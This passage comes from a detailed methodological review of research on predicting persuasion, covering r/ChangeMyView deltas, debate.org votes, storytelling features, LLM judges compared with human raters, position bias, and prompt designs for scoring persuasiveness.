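The labels made no difference on the forum. They helped on the other two collections, but the scores there were low. Random guessing among three equally common classes gives about 0.33, and the labels raised the score on the court arguments from just below that level to just above it. "Successful" also means something different in each collection. A court argument counts as successful if its side won the case, while an argument in Anthropic's collection counts as successful if a reader's agreement rose far enough after reading it.

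The gain may come from longer training rather than from the labels. Sudharsan and Pacheco trained the models with labels for five passes through the data in batches of 8, and those without for three passes in batches of 16, so the models with labels had more than three times as many updates. A fair test would train both for the same time. They also tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with two worked examples in its prompt and no further training. It scored 0.386 on Anthropic's collection, better than any of the RoBERTa models, and adding the labels to its prompt lowered this to 0.335.

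Labels for single segments still leave out how the statements in a discussion bear on each other. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026), in *Have You Been Convinced?*, tried to predict deltas from these links alone. They had LLMs split each discussion into short statements and decide which ones supported or attacked which others. In the simplest version, every statement starts with a strength of 1. A program then recalculates the strengths until they settle at values that satisfy

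$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u/0.2}}, \qquad u = 0.1 + S - 3A$$

$S$ is the combined strength of the statements that support this one, and $A$ is the combined strength of those that attack it. Attacks count three times because the LLMs found far more support than attack. The system predicts a delta if the strength of the OP's main claim changes by at least 0.3.

A statement that nothing supports or attacks settles at 0.62. If one such statement attacks the OP's claim and three support it, their effects cancel out and the claim also settles at 0.62. That is 0.38 below its starting point, so the system predicts a delta. With a fourth supporter, the claim settles at 0.97 and the system predicts no delta. In a graph this simple, the calculation amounts to counting supporters and attackers.

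On 384 discussions about health, migration, climate and European integration, 202 of them with a delta, a logistic regression on four simple counts, such as the number of direct attacks on the main claim, did slightly better than the system, with an AUC of 0.587 compared with 0.564. Bhargava and colleagues also prompted two LLMs to predict the outcome, and neither did much better than guessing, with or without the graph. The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 had an AUC of 0.523 with only the text of the discussion and 0.514 with the graph as well. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss went from 0.504 to 0.510.

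### Comparing the scores, and the problem of length and topic

The tests differ in what counts as an example and in how many examples have a delta:

| Test | One example | Share with a delta | Measure | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidey and McKeown | a matched pair | one reply in each pair | accuracy | 50% |
| Jo and colleagues | a comment that the OP answered | 7% | AUC | 0.50 |
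| Dutta and colleagues | a chain of comments | 15% | F1 | 0.26, by always answering yes |
| Sudharsan and Pacheco | a comment in one of three classes | one third | F1 | about 0.33 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | a whole discussion | 53% | AUC | 0.50 |

Even the "natural" mix depends on which comments a researcher keeps. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counts 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, of which 38,165 (1%) earned a delta. OPs replied to another 504,550 comments without awarding one. If only comments the OP answered are counted, the share with a delta rises to 7%, the same as in the test by Jo and colleagues.

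F1 scores are not comparable between datasets with different shares of examples that have a delta, because always answering yes earns a higher F1 when that share is larger. AUC does not have this problem. It is similar to accuracy on matched pairs, except that the two replies being ranked can come from different discussions.

Hidey and McKeown ran the same methods on both kinds of test, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of test affects the scores. On a set of opening replies, about a quarter of which had a delta, the AUC was 0.795 for their best network, 0.748 for the overlap features and 0.689 for the bag of words. On the matched pairs, each method's accuracy was about ten points lower than its AUC on the mixed set. The mixed set included many one-sentence replies, often questions to the OP, which are easy to rule out. A classifier can also do well on a mixed set by learning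 which topics produce more deltas. An AUC of 0.72 on a natural mix therefore doesn't show that a method is better than one with 65% accuracy on matched pairs.

Length could explain some of the remaining gains, and none of these five tests repeats the 2016 check of cutting both replies to the same length. Hidey and McKeown's pairs hold the topic roughly constant, but length alone gets about 60% right. In the three-class test, neutral comments are often short remarks such as "Yes, I agree", so length alone might separate many of them from the arguments. In Bhargava and colleagues' data, discussions with a delta averaged 78 sentences, compared with 108 for those without. Longer discussions presumably contain more attacks, so the four counts may partly measure length, but the paper has no length-only baseline.

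### Stories, curiosity and surprise

Some replies persuade by telling what happened to someone. *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025) ran an existing story detector on about a million comments from the 2016 collection. The detector found stories in 5.06% of comments with a delta and 4.63% of those without, a difference too small to be useful for prediction.

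The same four researchers, at the University of Groningen, found a much stronger association in *ARGUS*, where they measured storytelling by degree. Seven students annotated 620 posts and comments from discussions rich in stories, marking whether each text contained a story and rating its narrative features from 1 to 5. Agency means that clear characters drive the action, and event sequencing means that the events have an order in time. Suspense comes from hints about what will happen next, curiosity from missing details about what has already happened, and surprise from unexpected information that makes readers revise what they thought. The researchers dropped a sixth feature, the building of a fictional or realistic world, because it was so rare.

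The students often disagreed about what counts as a story, but some were consistently stricter than others. The team therefore trained small language models to predict the distribution of ratings instead of a single correct answer. The story model reached an F1 of 0.842 on held-out texts. Zero-shot Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly as high on stories (0.830) but only 0.197 on suspense, compared with 0.771 for the trained model.

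The team then scored 963,253 comments and fitted a regression for the probability $p$ of a delta:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{story} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{length} + u_{\text{author}} + u_{\text{OP}}$$

The last two terms allow for the fact that some people win, or award, more deltas than others. The result is an odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, which shows how the odds of a delta change when the story score rises by one standard deviation. It was 1.57, so a comment with a 1% chance of a delta would have a chance of about 1.6% with the higher score. Entering the five features together in place of the story score gave these odds ratios:

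| Feature | One standard deviation higher | Present instead of absent |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Suspense | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Event sequencing | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Agency | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Surprise | 0.89 | 1.51 |

Surprise appears harmful in one column and helpful in the other. The team attributes this to the yes-or-no label hiding a decline in the effect as surprise increases. Another possibility is that comments with a lot of surprise also tend to score high on curiosity and suspense, so the regression cannot reliably separate the three. The result for curiosity is more dependable because it is the largest in both columns.

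These associations hold after accounting for length, but *ARGUS* does not test how well they predict persuasion. It does not report how often a classifier using story scores would pick the right reply, or how much the scores would add to one that already uses the reply's words. The comparison group is also very broad. It includes brief remarks deep in a discussion, and the paper mentions no step that removes the OPs' own comments, which are very unlikely to earn a delta.

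The regression does not include topic, which the team leaves to future work. The term for each OP partly accounts for topic, since most OPs in the collection posted only once or twice. But topic could still plausibly explain at least part of the association. Earlier research that Nabhani and colleagues cite found more storytelling in discussions of lifestyle and personal decisions than in abstract ones, and Jo and colleagues found that OPs award deltas most readily on subjects such as food, clothing and everyday life.

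In the 2025 paper, stories appeared in 4.9% of comments in discussions that produced a delta and 4.1% in those that did not. The paper also compares participants within the successful discussions, which holds the topic fixed. The people who won deltas told stories slightly less often than the other participants, in an average of 5.4% of their comments against 5.6%. This comparison used the older yes-or-no detector, and *ARGUS* does not repeat it with the finer scores.

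## Judging debates: GPT-4 compared with individual human readers

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested four LLMs on political debates and concluded that the models performed on par with humans. The strongest, GPT-4, agreed with the majority of voters about which side had argued more convincingly in 60.50% of debates, while an individual voter agreed with the majority 60.69% of the time. These rates are nearly equal partly because the voters agreed so little with each other.

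### The debates and the voters

The debates come from debate.org, a now-closed website where two users argued for and against a claim in up to five rounds and other users voted. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) first collected them for research. Voters answered "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" to record which side they had agreed with before the debate, which they agreed with afterwards, and which had made the more convincing arguments. Users could also fill in a profile with their age, gender, education, party and religion, and their positions on 48 "big issues" such as gun rights and the minimum wage, though most left much of it blank. Each debate therefore has reactions from several readers and some facts about who they were, whereas a delta records one reader's reaction.

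Rescala and colleagues selected 833 political debates with at least two complete rounds and three votes, in which neither debater wrote much more than the other. Some titles, such as "US Hegemony", do not show what the Pro side is defending, so the team wrote a clear proposition for each debate ("U.S. hegemony is desirable"). They kept 4,871 votes from users with fairly complete profiles. For predictions about individual voters, they used a smaller set of 751 votes on 121 debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment.

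The four models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, all in versions from 2023. They worked zero-shot on three tasks:

- **Convincing side:** given the debate, say who made the more convincing arguments. The right answer is the majority vote.
- **Stance before:** given only the proposition and a voter's demographic profile, say whether the voter agreed with it before the debate.
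- **Stance after:** given the profile and the debate, say which side the voter agreed with afterwards.

The team cut the last rounds from long debates to fit the smallest model's input limit, so GPT-4 sometimes judged less text than the voters could read.

| | Convincing side | Stance before | Stance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.50% | 42.82% | 44.38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.74% | 41.73% | 38.97% |
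| Llama 2 | 24.91% | 41.56% | 41.24% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.69% | 41.39% | 42.28% |
| All four combined | 61.94% | 45.91% | 46.86% |
| People | 60.69% | 39.32% | 39.86% |
| Random guessing | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

In the first column, "people" means the voters themselves. In the other two it means paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, who saw a voter's profile and tried to predict that voter's answer. (Mistral's score for the stance after the debate is doubtful, because it lies outside the paper's own confidence interval for it, 32.06% to 38.28%.)

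Only GPT-4 came close to the voters at picking the convincing side. Llama 2 did worse than guessing, but its score may understate its ability. It never gave the required one-word answer, so a program took the first "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" in its response. That word could easily be the wrong one in a sentence that mentions both sides.

### Why matching one voter is a low bar

Voters said which side they personally found more convincing, not which side they thought the majority would choose, and their answers reflect their politics, their patience and what they already knew. The 60.69% therefore measures how typical a voter's opinion was, and is weak evidence of how well a person could judge what convinces others. People asked to guess which side most readers would choose might do better, but Rescala and colleagues did not ask anyone to do this.

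The more voters disagree, the easier it is for a judge to side with the majority as often as a typical voter does. If every debate split its voters 90 to 10, a typical voter would be with the majority 90% of the time, and a judge would need 90% to match that. If that rate is about 60%, a judge can match it while missing the majority's choice in two debates out of five. The paper also gives no score for always choosing the most common answer, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's lead over random guessing comes from reading the arguments.

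On the other hand, nobody could have reached 100%, because the kept votes come to only about six per debate and a different six voters might have chosen the other side. Suppose that five people vote on a debate without ties, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the side that most readers would prefer. The majority of the five will then favour that side only 68% of the time. A judge who always knows which side most readers would prefer scores 68%, and a sixth reader who simply gives an opinion scores

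$$0.6 \times 0.683 + 0.4 \times 0.317 = 0.537,$$

or 54%. But one of the original five agrees with the majority 70% of the time on average, because each of them has helped to make it. Counting voters' own votes can thus make an ordinary voter look better than a perfect judge.

Rescala and colleagues describe their benchmark in two different ways. Their methods section defines it as the share of voters who agreed with the majority, which would include each voter's own vote, while their results section describes it as agreement with the remaining votes. If the methods section is right, the comparison favours the voters, and GPT-4 predicted the majority vote better than an additional reader would have.

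### Predicting what a particular voter thinks

On the two tasks about individual voters, the models and the workers all scored close to 40%, not far above guessing. They seem to have relied on similar stereotypes. One worker reasoned that a white, female Democrat would probably support gay rights, and the team found similar assumptions in all the models' explanations.

The workers were also at a disadvantage because they answered between December 2023 and March 2024, years after the debates took place. The collection runs from October 2007 to September 2018, according to *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), and American opinion on gay marriage changed a great deal over those years. The models' prompts included the date of the debate, but the questions for the workers, as the paper reproduces them, did not. The workers were strangers doing an eleven-minute task for $2.25,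 so their scores don't show how well a campaign professional or a friend of the voter would have done.

Although the models had similar scores, they often gave different answers. Cohen's kappa between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.27 for the stance before the debate, and it was 0.13 or lower for every other pair of models. Combining judges that make different mistakes can cancel some of them out, so the team used the four models' answers as features in a logistic regression. The regression scored about three points higher than GPT-4 alone on the stance before the debate and two and a half points higher on the stance after it, and it did significantly better than the workers on both. For the convincing side, the gain was only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The regression had an advantage over the workers because it was trained on other votes in the same collection and could reflect,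 for instance, how often voters on these topics answer "Tie".

Classifiers trained directly on the profiles did much better. The team trained one XGBoost classifier per topic to predict a voter's stance before the debate from their demographics and positions on the big issues. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The classifiers' accuracy was 55.34% in the paper's results table and 58.25% in its text, both well above the accuracy of every LLM and the workers. The profiles evidently contain information that neither the prompted models nor the workers used.

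Some of that information is close to the answer. The 48 big issues include abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, the subjects of these debates, so a profile could state the voter's position on the question. The models' main prompts contained only demographics. When the team added the big issues, GPT-4's score went from 42.70% to 42.46%, and Llama 2's fell from 41.30% to 38.92%. GPT-4 scored highest, at 45.03%, when it had the big issues and had to reason before answering, but this was within the margin of error of its other scores.

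Predicting a voter's stance after a debate hardly tests whether a model can tell when an argument changes someone's mind. A voter who opposes the death penalty before a debate will usually oppose it afterwards, so a judge could do well by predicting the earlier stance and ignoring the arguments. Reading the debate raised GPT-4's score only 1.6 points above its score for predicting the earlier stance. A direct test would use only voters who switched and have the model predict which side they moved towards.

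### Newer comparisons with human raters

Two studies from 2026 report closer agreement between LLM judges and people, on different material. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write thousands of arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. They then compared the choices of an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with those of 288 people in the United States. Each person read ten pairs of arguments from a set of fifty and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. Both arguments in a pair supported the ban, so nobody could simply choose the side they agreed with.

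The judge chose the same argument as the majority of people in 72.0% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. But these two figures are not directly comparable, since a majority of nearly sixty people is much more predictable than any one of them. The average rater sided with the majority 65.2% of the time. Two raters who each do so, independently, agree with each other in about

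$$0.652^2 + 0.348^2 = 0.546$$

of cases, so agreement of 56% between individuals is what one would expect from people who side with the majority about 65% of the time. The fair comparison for the judge's 72.0% is 65.2%. With only fifty pairs, the judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, and the difference may be chance.

The same arithmetic estimates how often the judge would agree with a single reader. If the judge matches the majority in 72% of pairs and an average reader does so in 65.2%, the two agree in roughly 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57% of pairs. Two readers would agree with each other about as often. On r/ChangeMyView, a judge has to predict the reaction of a single reader, the original poster.

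Bamberger and colleagues also report that the judge matched or exceeded a human rater's agreement with the other raters in 84.1% of comparisons. This figure includes every case in which the judge and the rater chose the same argument, which would happen half the time if the judge chose at random. In the other half, a random judge would agree less with the other raters whenever the rater was with the majority, which was 65% of the time. It would therefore match or exceed the rater in about 67% of comparisons, so the judge's advantage over chance is about 17 percentage points.

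Length may also explain some of the pairs on which people and the judge differed, if it influences people less than it influences the judge's rankings. Across the thousands of plastics arguments that GPT-5-mini had ranked, length alone accounted for 48% of the variation in rank, measured on arguments held out from the calculation.

In *MA2P*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a system for persuasive conversations in which several LLM agents work out what a person wants and believes before one of them writes the next message. To see whether this helped, they gave GPT-4o mini two conversations from the same scenario and asked whether the second was better than the first, comparable or worse. Two master's students in computer science did the same for 400 comparisons, 200 each.

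The team measured agreement by weighted kappa, which treats confusing "better" with "worse" as more serious than confusing either with "comparable":

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

The labels are numbered 1 to 3 from worse to better. $o_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that the judge labelled $i$ and the student labelled $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between neighbouring labels counts as 1 and one between opposite labels as 4.

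The weighted kappa between the judge and the students was 0.549, averaged over the two students. As a hypothetical example, if the judge and a student each answered "better" in half of 200 comparisons, "comparable" in 30% and "worse" in 20%, they would reach this score by giving the same label 120 times, neighbouring labels 70 times and opposite labels 10 times. Ordinary kappa for the same answers would be only 0.35, so the 0.549 is not comparable with the unweighted figures elsewhere. There is also no human score to compare it with, because the two students rated different conversations and their agreement with each other is unknown.

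Both studies measured rated persuasiveness. Bamberger and colleagues did not measure their raters' views on a plastics ban before and after reading. They distinguish a preference for an argument from its effect on a reader, and leave that effect to future experiments. In the conversations Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini played the person being persuaded, so there was no human whose view could change. The same model then served as the judge, and the students rated how well one program had persuaded another. Agreement with deltas is a harder test, and the models Chen and colleagues used did only slightly better than chance on it.

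### What the reader brings

A judge given only the text must give the same answer for every reader. Durmus and Cardie measured how much this matters using voters who had changed their stance during a debate, so their experiment is closer to predicting deltas than most work on debate.org. They chose debates between people of different religious positions, such as an atheist and a Christian, and kept the voters who shared one of the two positions. The task was to predict which debater had persuaded each voter.

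For debates about religion, always choosing the more common winning side was right 56.10% of the time. Knowing only which debater shared the voter's religious position raised accuracy to 65.37%. The best combination of language features, personal pronouns and the positive or negative associations of words, also reached 65.37%. Combining the voter's religion with the word associations gave 66.42%.

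Durmus and Cardie conclude from their experiments as a whole that prior beliefs matter more than language. In these religion debates, the two predicted votes equally well, even though prior beliefs were represented by a single fact about the reader and language by the best set of measurements of the text. Voters were not necessarily judging arguments by the debater's religion. A Christian who starts undecided and ends up agreeing with the Christian debater may have settled on a view they were always likely to hold.

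They also calculated that a text-only method could score at most 92.86% on these religion debates, because some debates moved voters in opposite directions and any single answer is wrong for some of them. The true limit is probably lower, since a debate that moved only one voter cannot show any disagreement.

Personality may matter as well. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) gave 637 Mechanical Turk workers a short personality questionnaire. The workers used a slider to mark their position on topics such as abortion, gun control and climate change, before and after reading about the topic. Some read a balanced professional summary of both sides, and others read a short exchange from an internet forum that was either strongly factual or strongly emotional.

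The balanced summaries moved people most, and factual and emotional exchanges did not differ overall in their effect. People who began near either end of the slider moved by 0.43 points on average, and everyone else by 0.51. The paper gives the slider's range as −5 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, but the shifts are small on either scale. No control group marked the slider twice without reading anything, so some of the movement could come from people marking it imprecisely. Someone who starts at the end of the slider can move in only one direction, which could contribute to the gap between the groups.

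Lukin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a reader would move strongly in one direction, move strongly in the other, or stay roughly where they were. They compared a version that knew only the reader's earlier position and the argument with one that also knew the reader's scores on five personality traits:

| Text | F1 without personality | F1 with personality |
|---|---|---|
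| Balanced summary | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Factual exchange | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Personality helped most with emotional exchanges, although accuracy there rose only from 53% to 56%. Openness to experience was the most useful single trait. Lukin and colleagues infer that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more easily convinced by emotional arguments, but the classifier's higher F1 score does not establish that, because a trait can improve predictions whether it makes people easier or harder to persuade.

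Facts about readers therefore help trained classifiers, as Al-Khatib and colleagues also found on r/ChangeMyView. It is less clear that they help an LLM judge. The models that Rescala and colleagues tested did little or no better when given readers' stances on the big issues. The team never tested the models without any profile, so the experiment does not show whether demographics helped. Those models are several generations old, and a newer one might make better use of the same profile. But a prompted model still has to infer how people with a given profile would vote, whereas a classifier is trained on such people's votes.

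### Anthropic's attempt to score persuasion with a model

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring model persuasiveness*, which tested language models as writers of arguments rather than as judges. People read arguments written by humans and by several Claude models, and the researchers measured how far the readers' views shifted. Within each size class of model, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then the newest and most capable of the models, were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones in persuasiveness. Sudharsan and Pacheco took their Anthropic arguments from this study.

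Anthropic also tried using models as evaluators. Much as it did with people, it presented a claim, added an argument and measured the shift in views. The resulting scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness", according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic?* The passage does not include the size of the correlation, and the models were from early 2024.

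Anthropic's result still seems at odds with the conclusion that GPT-4 judges arguments as well as people do. One likely reason is that the tasks differed. GPT-4 had to name the side that most voters found more convincing, in debates where the two sides could differ greatly in skill. Anthropic's models had to reproduce how far a single argument would shift people's views, which depends heavily on what the readers thought beforehand. A model could often recognise the better debater and still be poor at estimating how much anyone's opinion will move.

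## Comparing prompt designs on the same pairs of replies

The wording of a prompt changes how often an LLM judge picks the reply that earned the delta, but usually by only a few percentage points. Labruna and colleagues tested several designs on the 807 held-out pairs from 2016, where guessing would score 50%. Simple prompts that included the original post scored about 60%. The team's own method, which adds a small trained network, reached 64.5% with its best model.

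The five models were Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's o3. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models might do better.

### Zero-shot judgement in 2023

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, had already tested 13 models on 25 social science tasks, one of which used r/ChangeMyView. For that task, the models read 434 threads, each starting from a root reply, and answered yes or no to whether the reply would convince them if they were the original poster. The team averaged each model's results over five phrasings of the instructions.

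They scored the answers by macro F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", on a scale of 0 to 100. If half the threads earned a delta, a judge that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro F1 is 33.3. Random answers give 50. The best zero-shot model, a late version of GPT-3, scored 53.9, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14. GPT-3.5 scored 51.7 and GPT-4 scored 28.6. A classifier the team had trained on the task scored exactly 33.3, which suggests it gave every thread the same answer.

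Some of the lowest scores probably reflect unusable answers rather than bad judgement. The smallest model, with 80 million parameters, scored 9.2 zero-shot and 55.9 with three worked examples, which is higher than any zero-shot result. Three examples can hardly have taught such a small model what persuades people, but they could have taught it the required answer format. With five examples, its score fell to 45.0.

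### Showing the model both replies

Labruna and colleagues began with direct comparison. Their prompt contained the two replies without the original post and asked which had more potential to change someone's opinion. They ran the test with the winning reply always first, always second, and in random order. (They left o3 out of this and several later tests to save money.)

| Model | Winner shown first | Winner shown second | Random order |
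|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 31.4% | 85.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 37.6% | 78.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35.4% | 84.0% | 60.4% |

All four models strongly preferred whichever reply came second. The first two columns also set a minimum on the share of verdicts that depended on order. Llama was right in 81.7% of pairs when the winning reply came second and 30.7% when it came first. The 51-point difference can come only from pairs in which Llama chose the second reply both times, so at least 51% of its verdicts changed with the order. For the other models, the minimum is between 41% and 54%.

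If Llama never chose the first reply both times, it picked the winner in both orders in 30.7% of pairs and the loser in both orders in 18.3%, so its consistent verdicts were right 63% of the time. If it sometimes did choose the first reply both times, that figure would be higher. The same calculation gives at least 68% for Gemma, 63% for Gemini 1.5 and 69% for Gemini 2.0. Running every comparison in both orders and keeping only the consistent verdicts would therefore improve accuracy, but it would leave about half the pairs without a verdict.

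Position bias is common in other tasks too, but its size and direction depend on the model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two texts reversed the preference in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The most common finding in the earlier research it cites was a preference for the first text. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons of summaries, and the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little preference for either position.

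Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the second text gives the same answer every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found severe position bias in two commercially deployed judges whose test–retest reliability was above 0.95. They tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026.

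Instead of discarding the inconsistent verdicts, a researcher can estimate the bias and remove it. Arnaudo and colleagues do this with a formula for the probability that a judge prefers the first of two texts:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta + \beta)}}$$

$\Delta$ is how much better the judge rates the first text than the second, and $\beta$ is the bonus or penalty for coming first. As a rough illustration, if every pair were equally hard, Llama's two accuracies would correspond to a $\beta$ of −1.15 and a difference of 0.34 between winner and loser. If $\beta$ were zero, Llama would pick the winner 58% of the time.

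When neither prompt included the post, three of the four models were more accurate when they compared the two replies directly, in random order, than when they scored each reply separately. Labruna and colleagues abandoned direct comparison because of its bias, but they never tested it with the post included, so their results don't show that it is a worse design once the order is balanced.

They also tried a version in which the models compared paraphrases of the replies, in random order and with five different prompts. Accuracy was between 50.7% and 53.7%. They attribute this method to Ziems and colleagues, who paraphrased the instructions and left the replies unchanged. Paraphrasing a reply may remove the wording that made it persuasive, which could partly explain the low accuracy.

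### Scoring one reply at a time

The team then tested four versions of independent scoring on a scale from 1 to 10, with and without the original post and with and without a request for an explanation:

| Prompt contains | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 56.7% | 53.8% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Reply and post | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.0% | 60.8% | 59.0% |
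| Reply, with explanation | 56.3% | 60.7% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 58.2% |
| Reply and post, with explanation | 54.5% | 58.2% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 60.4% |

Adding the post raised the accuracy of all five models by 2.8 to 6.0 points, the most consistent result in the study. Without the post, a model cannot check whether a reply addresses the OP's view. The result also agrees with the 2016 finding that comparing a reply with the post is more informative than examining the reply's style.

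Asking for an explanation had no consistent effect. In prompts without the post, it raised Gemma's accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered Llama's by 0.4. In prompts with the post, it lowered accuracy for three models, including Llama by 5.0 points, and raised it slightly for the other two.

These results are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because both prompts asked for the score first and the explanation afterwards. An LLM writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the score cannot have influenced it. (o3 is an exception because it reasons before answering, whatever the prompt.) Gemma's gain of 6.9 points, or about 56 pairs, must therefore come from the changed wording of the request, which shows how much results can vary for reasons unrelated to the design being tested.

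Ties add more noise. In the team's later experiments, most scores were between 6 and 8, and if simple scores cluster in the same way, many pairs will tie. The team broke ties by having an LLM rewrite the replies and scoring the new versions, with heavier rewriting each time until the scores differed. The winner of a tied pair may depend on how the LLM happened to reword the replies. If 20% of pairs were tied and the tie-breaking was right half the time, a judge with 60% accuracy overall would be right on 62.5% of the untied pairs.

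Scoring each reply independently does not remove every effect of position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models scoring a text against a list of described grades tend to favor grades at certain positions in the list. The prompts used on the forum pairs had no such list. A general tendency to give a particular score, such as 7, would affect both replies equally, but it would also produce more ties.

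### Scoring one persuasion technique at a time

The method that Labruna and colleagues propose is called Multi-Strategy Persuasion Scoring. It uses six persuasion techniques from earlier research on news and propaganda, and it works as follows:

1. The model receives the definition of one technique, the original post and one reply. It writes an analysis of the reply's strengths and weaknesses, and of whether the reply uses the technique. The prompt tells it to assume that the technique is absent if it is not certain.
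2. A second prompt contains the post, the reply and this analysis. The model writes a brief explanation and then gives the reply a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10.
3. The program repeats both steps for the other five techniques, and then does the same for the other reply.
4. The six scores for each reply go into a simple average or a small neural network, which picks the winner.

A pair takes 24 prompts instead of two. As an invented example, take the post arguing for free buses. One reply says that fares pay for the night buses, which the poorest workers depend on. The other says that free buses are a bribe from a council that cannot even fill its potholes. The scores might be:

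| Technique | Meaning | Night buses | Potholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | targets a person or group instead of the topic | 6 | 7 |
| Justification | supports a statement with an explanation or appeal | 8 | 4 |
| Simplification | reduces a problem to too few causes, consequences or choices | 6 | 5 |
| Distraction | draws attention away from the main topic | 6 | 6 |
| Call | urges the reader to act or think in some way, without arguing | 6 | 5 |
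| Manipulative wording | uses loaded, exaggerated or confusing language | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The averaging version picks the night-bus reply, 6.5 to 5.7. This treats every technique as equally important and a high score as always good.

The network can learn other rules, such as counting high scores for attacks on reputation against a reply if replies with such scores tended to lose in the training pairs. It also receives three summaries of each reply's scores: their average, their variance and their entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread over the six techniques. In the example, the variances are 0.58 and 1.22, the higher one belonging to the pothole reply, whose scores are more uneven. The entropies are 1.785 and 1.772, both near the maximum of 1.792, so entropy adds little when the scores are this similar. The six scores and three summaries for each reply give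 the network 18 inputs. The team trained it on 2,746 pairs and used another 710 to choose its settings.

### How much the techniques add

The team ran several controls to test whether the advantage came from the techniques themselves. In one, the model wrote a general analysis of the reply's persuasiveness before scoring it, with no mention of techniques. Another added "Let's think step by step" to that prompt. A third tested whether longer prompts explained the advantage, using six long, differently worded requests for a general analysis and averaging the six scores.

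| Method (all include the post) | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.0% | 60.8% | 59.0% |
| General analysis, then score | 53.5% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 60.1% | not tested |
| The same, "step by step" | 58.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 60.7% | not tested |
| Six general scores, averaged | 57.5% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 58.4% | not tested |
| Six technique scores, averaged | 60.7% | 62.8% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 60.6% |
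| Six technique scores, network | 61.3% | 63.7% | 63.1% | 62.7% | 64.5% |

In these controls, the models write their analysis before the score, so they are a better test of reasoning than the earlier explanation prompts. Asking for a general analysis did not improve accuracy, which averaged 58.7% over four models, compared with 60.4% when the same models gave only a score. Telling the models to think step by step raised Llama's accuracy by 4.6 points, lowered Gemma's by 3.8 and hardly changed the other two.

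Averaged technique scores did better than six averaged general scores for every model tested, by 0.1 to 5.2 points. Because both methods average six scores, which makes ties less likely, the difference suggests that the descriptions of techniques help in a way that longer prompts and repetition do not. However, the technique scores did only 1.2 points better on average than a plain request for a score, or about ten pairs, and Gemini 1.5 did worse with the techniques.

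With 807 pairs, chance alone makes each of these figures uncertain. For an accuracy of 64%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{807}} = 0.033,$$

or 3.3 points in either direction. Two methods tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. McNemar's test does this, and Labruna and colleagues used it to compare the network with the average. The network was more accurate with all five models, but the difference was significant only for o3 (p = 0.03), where it was about 32 pairs. If the five tests were independent and the network had no real advantage, at least one would reach that level by luck about one time in seven.

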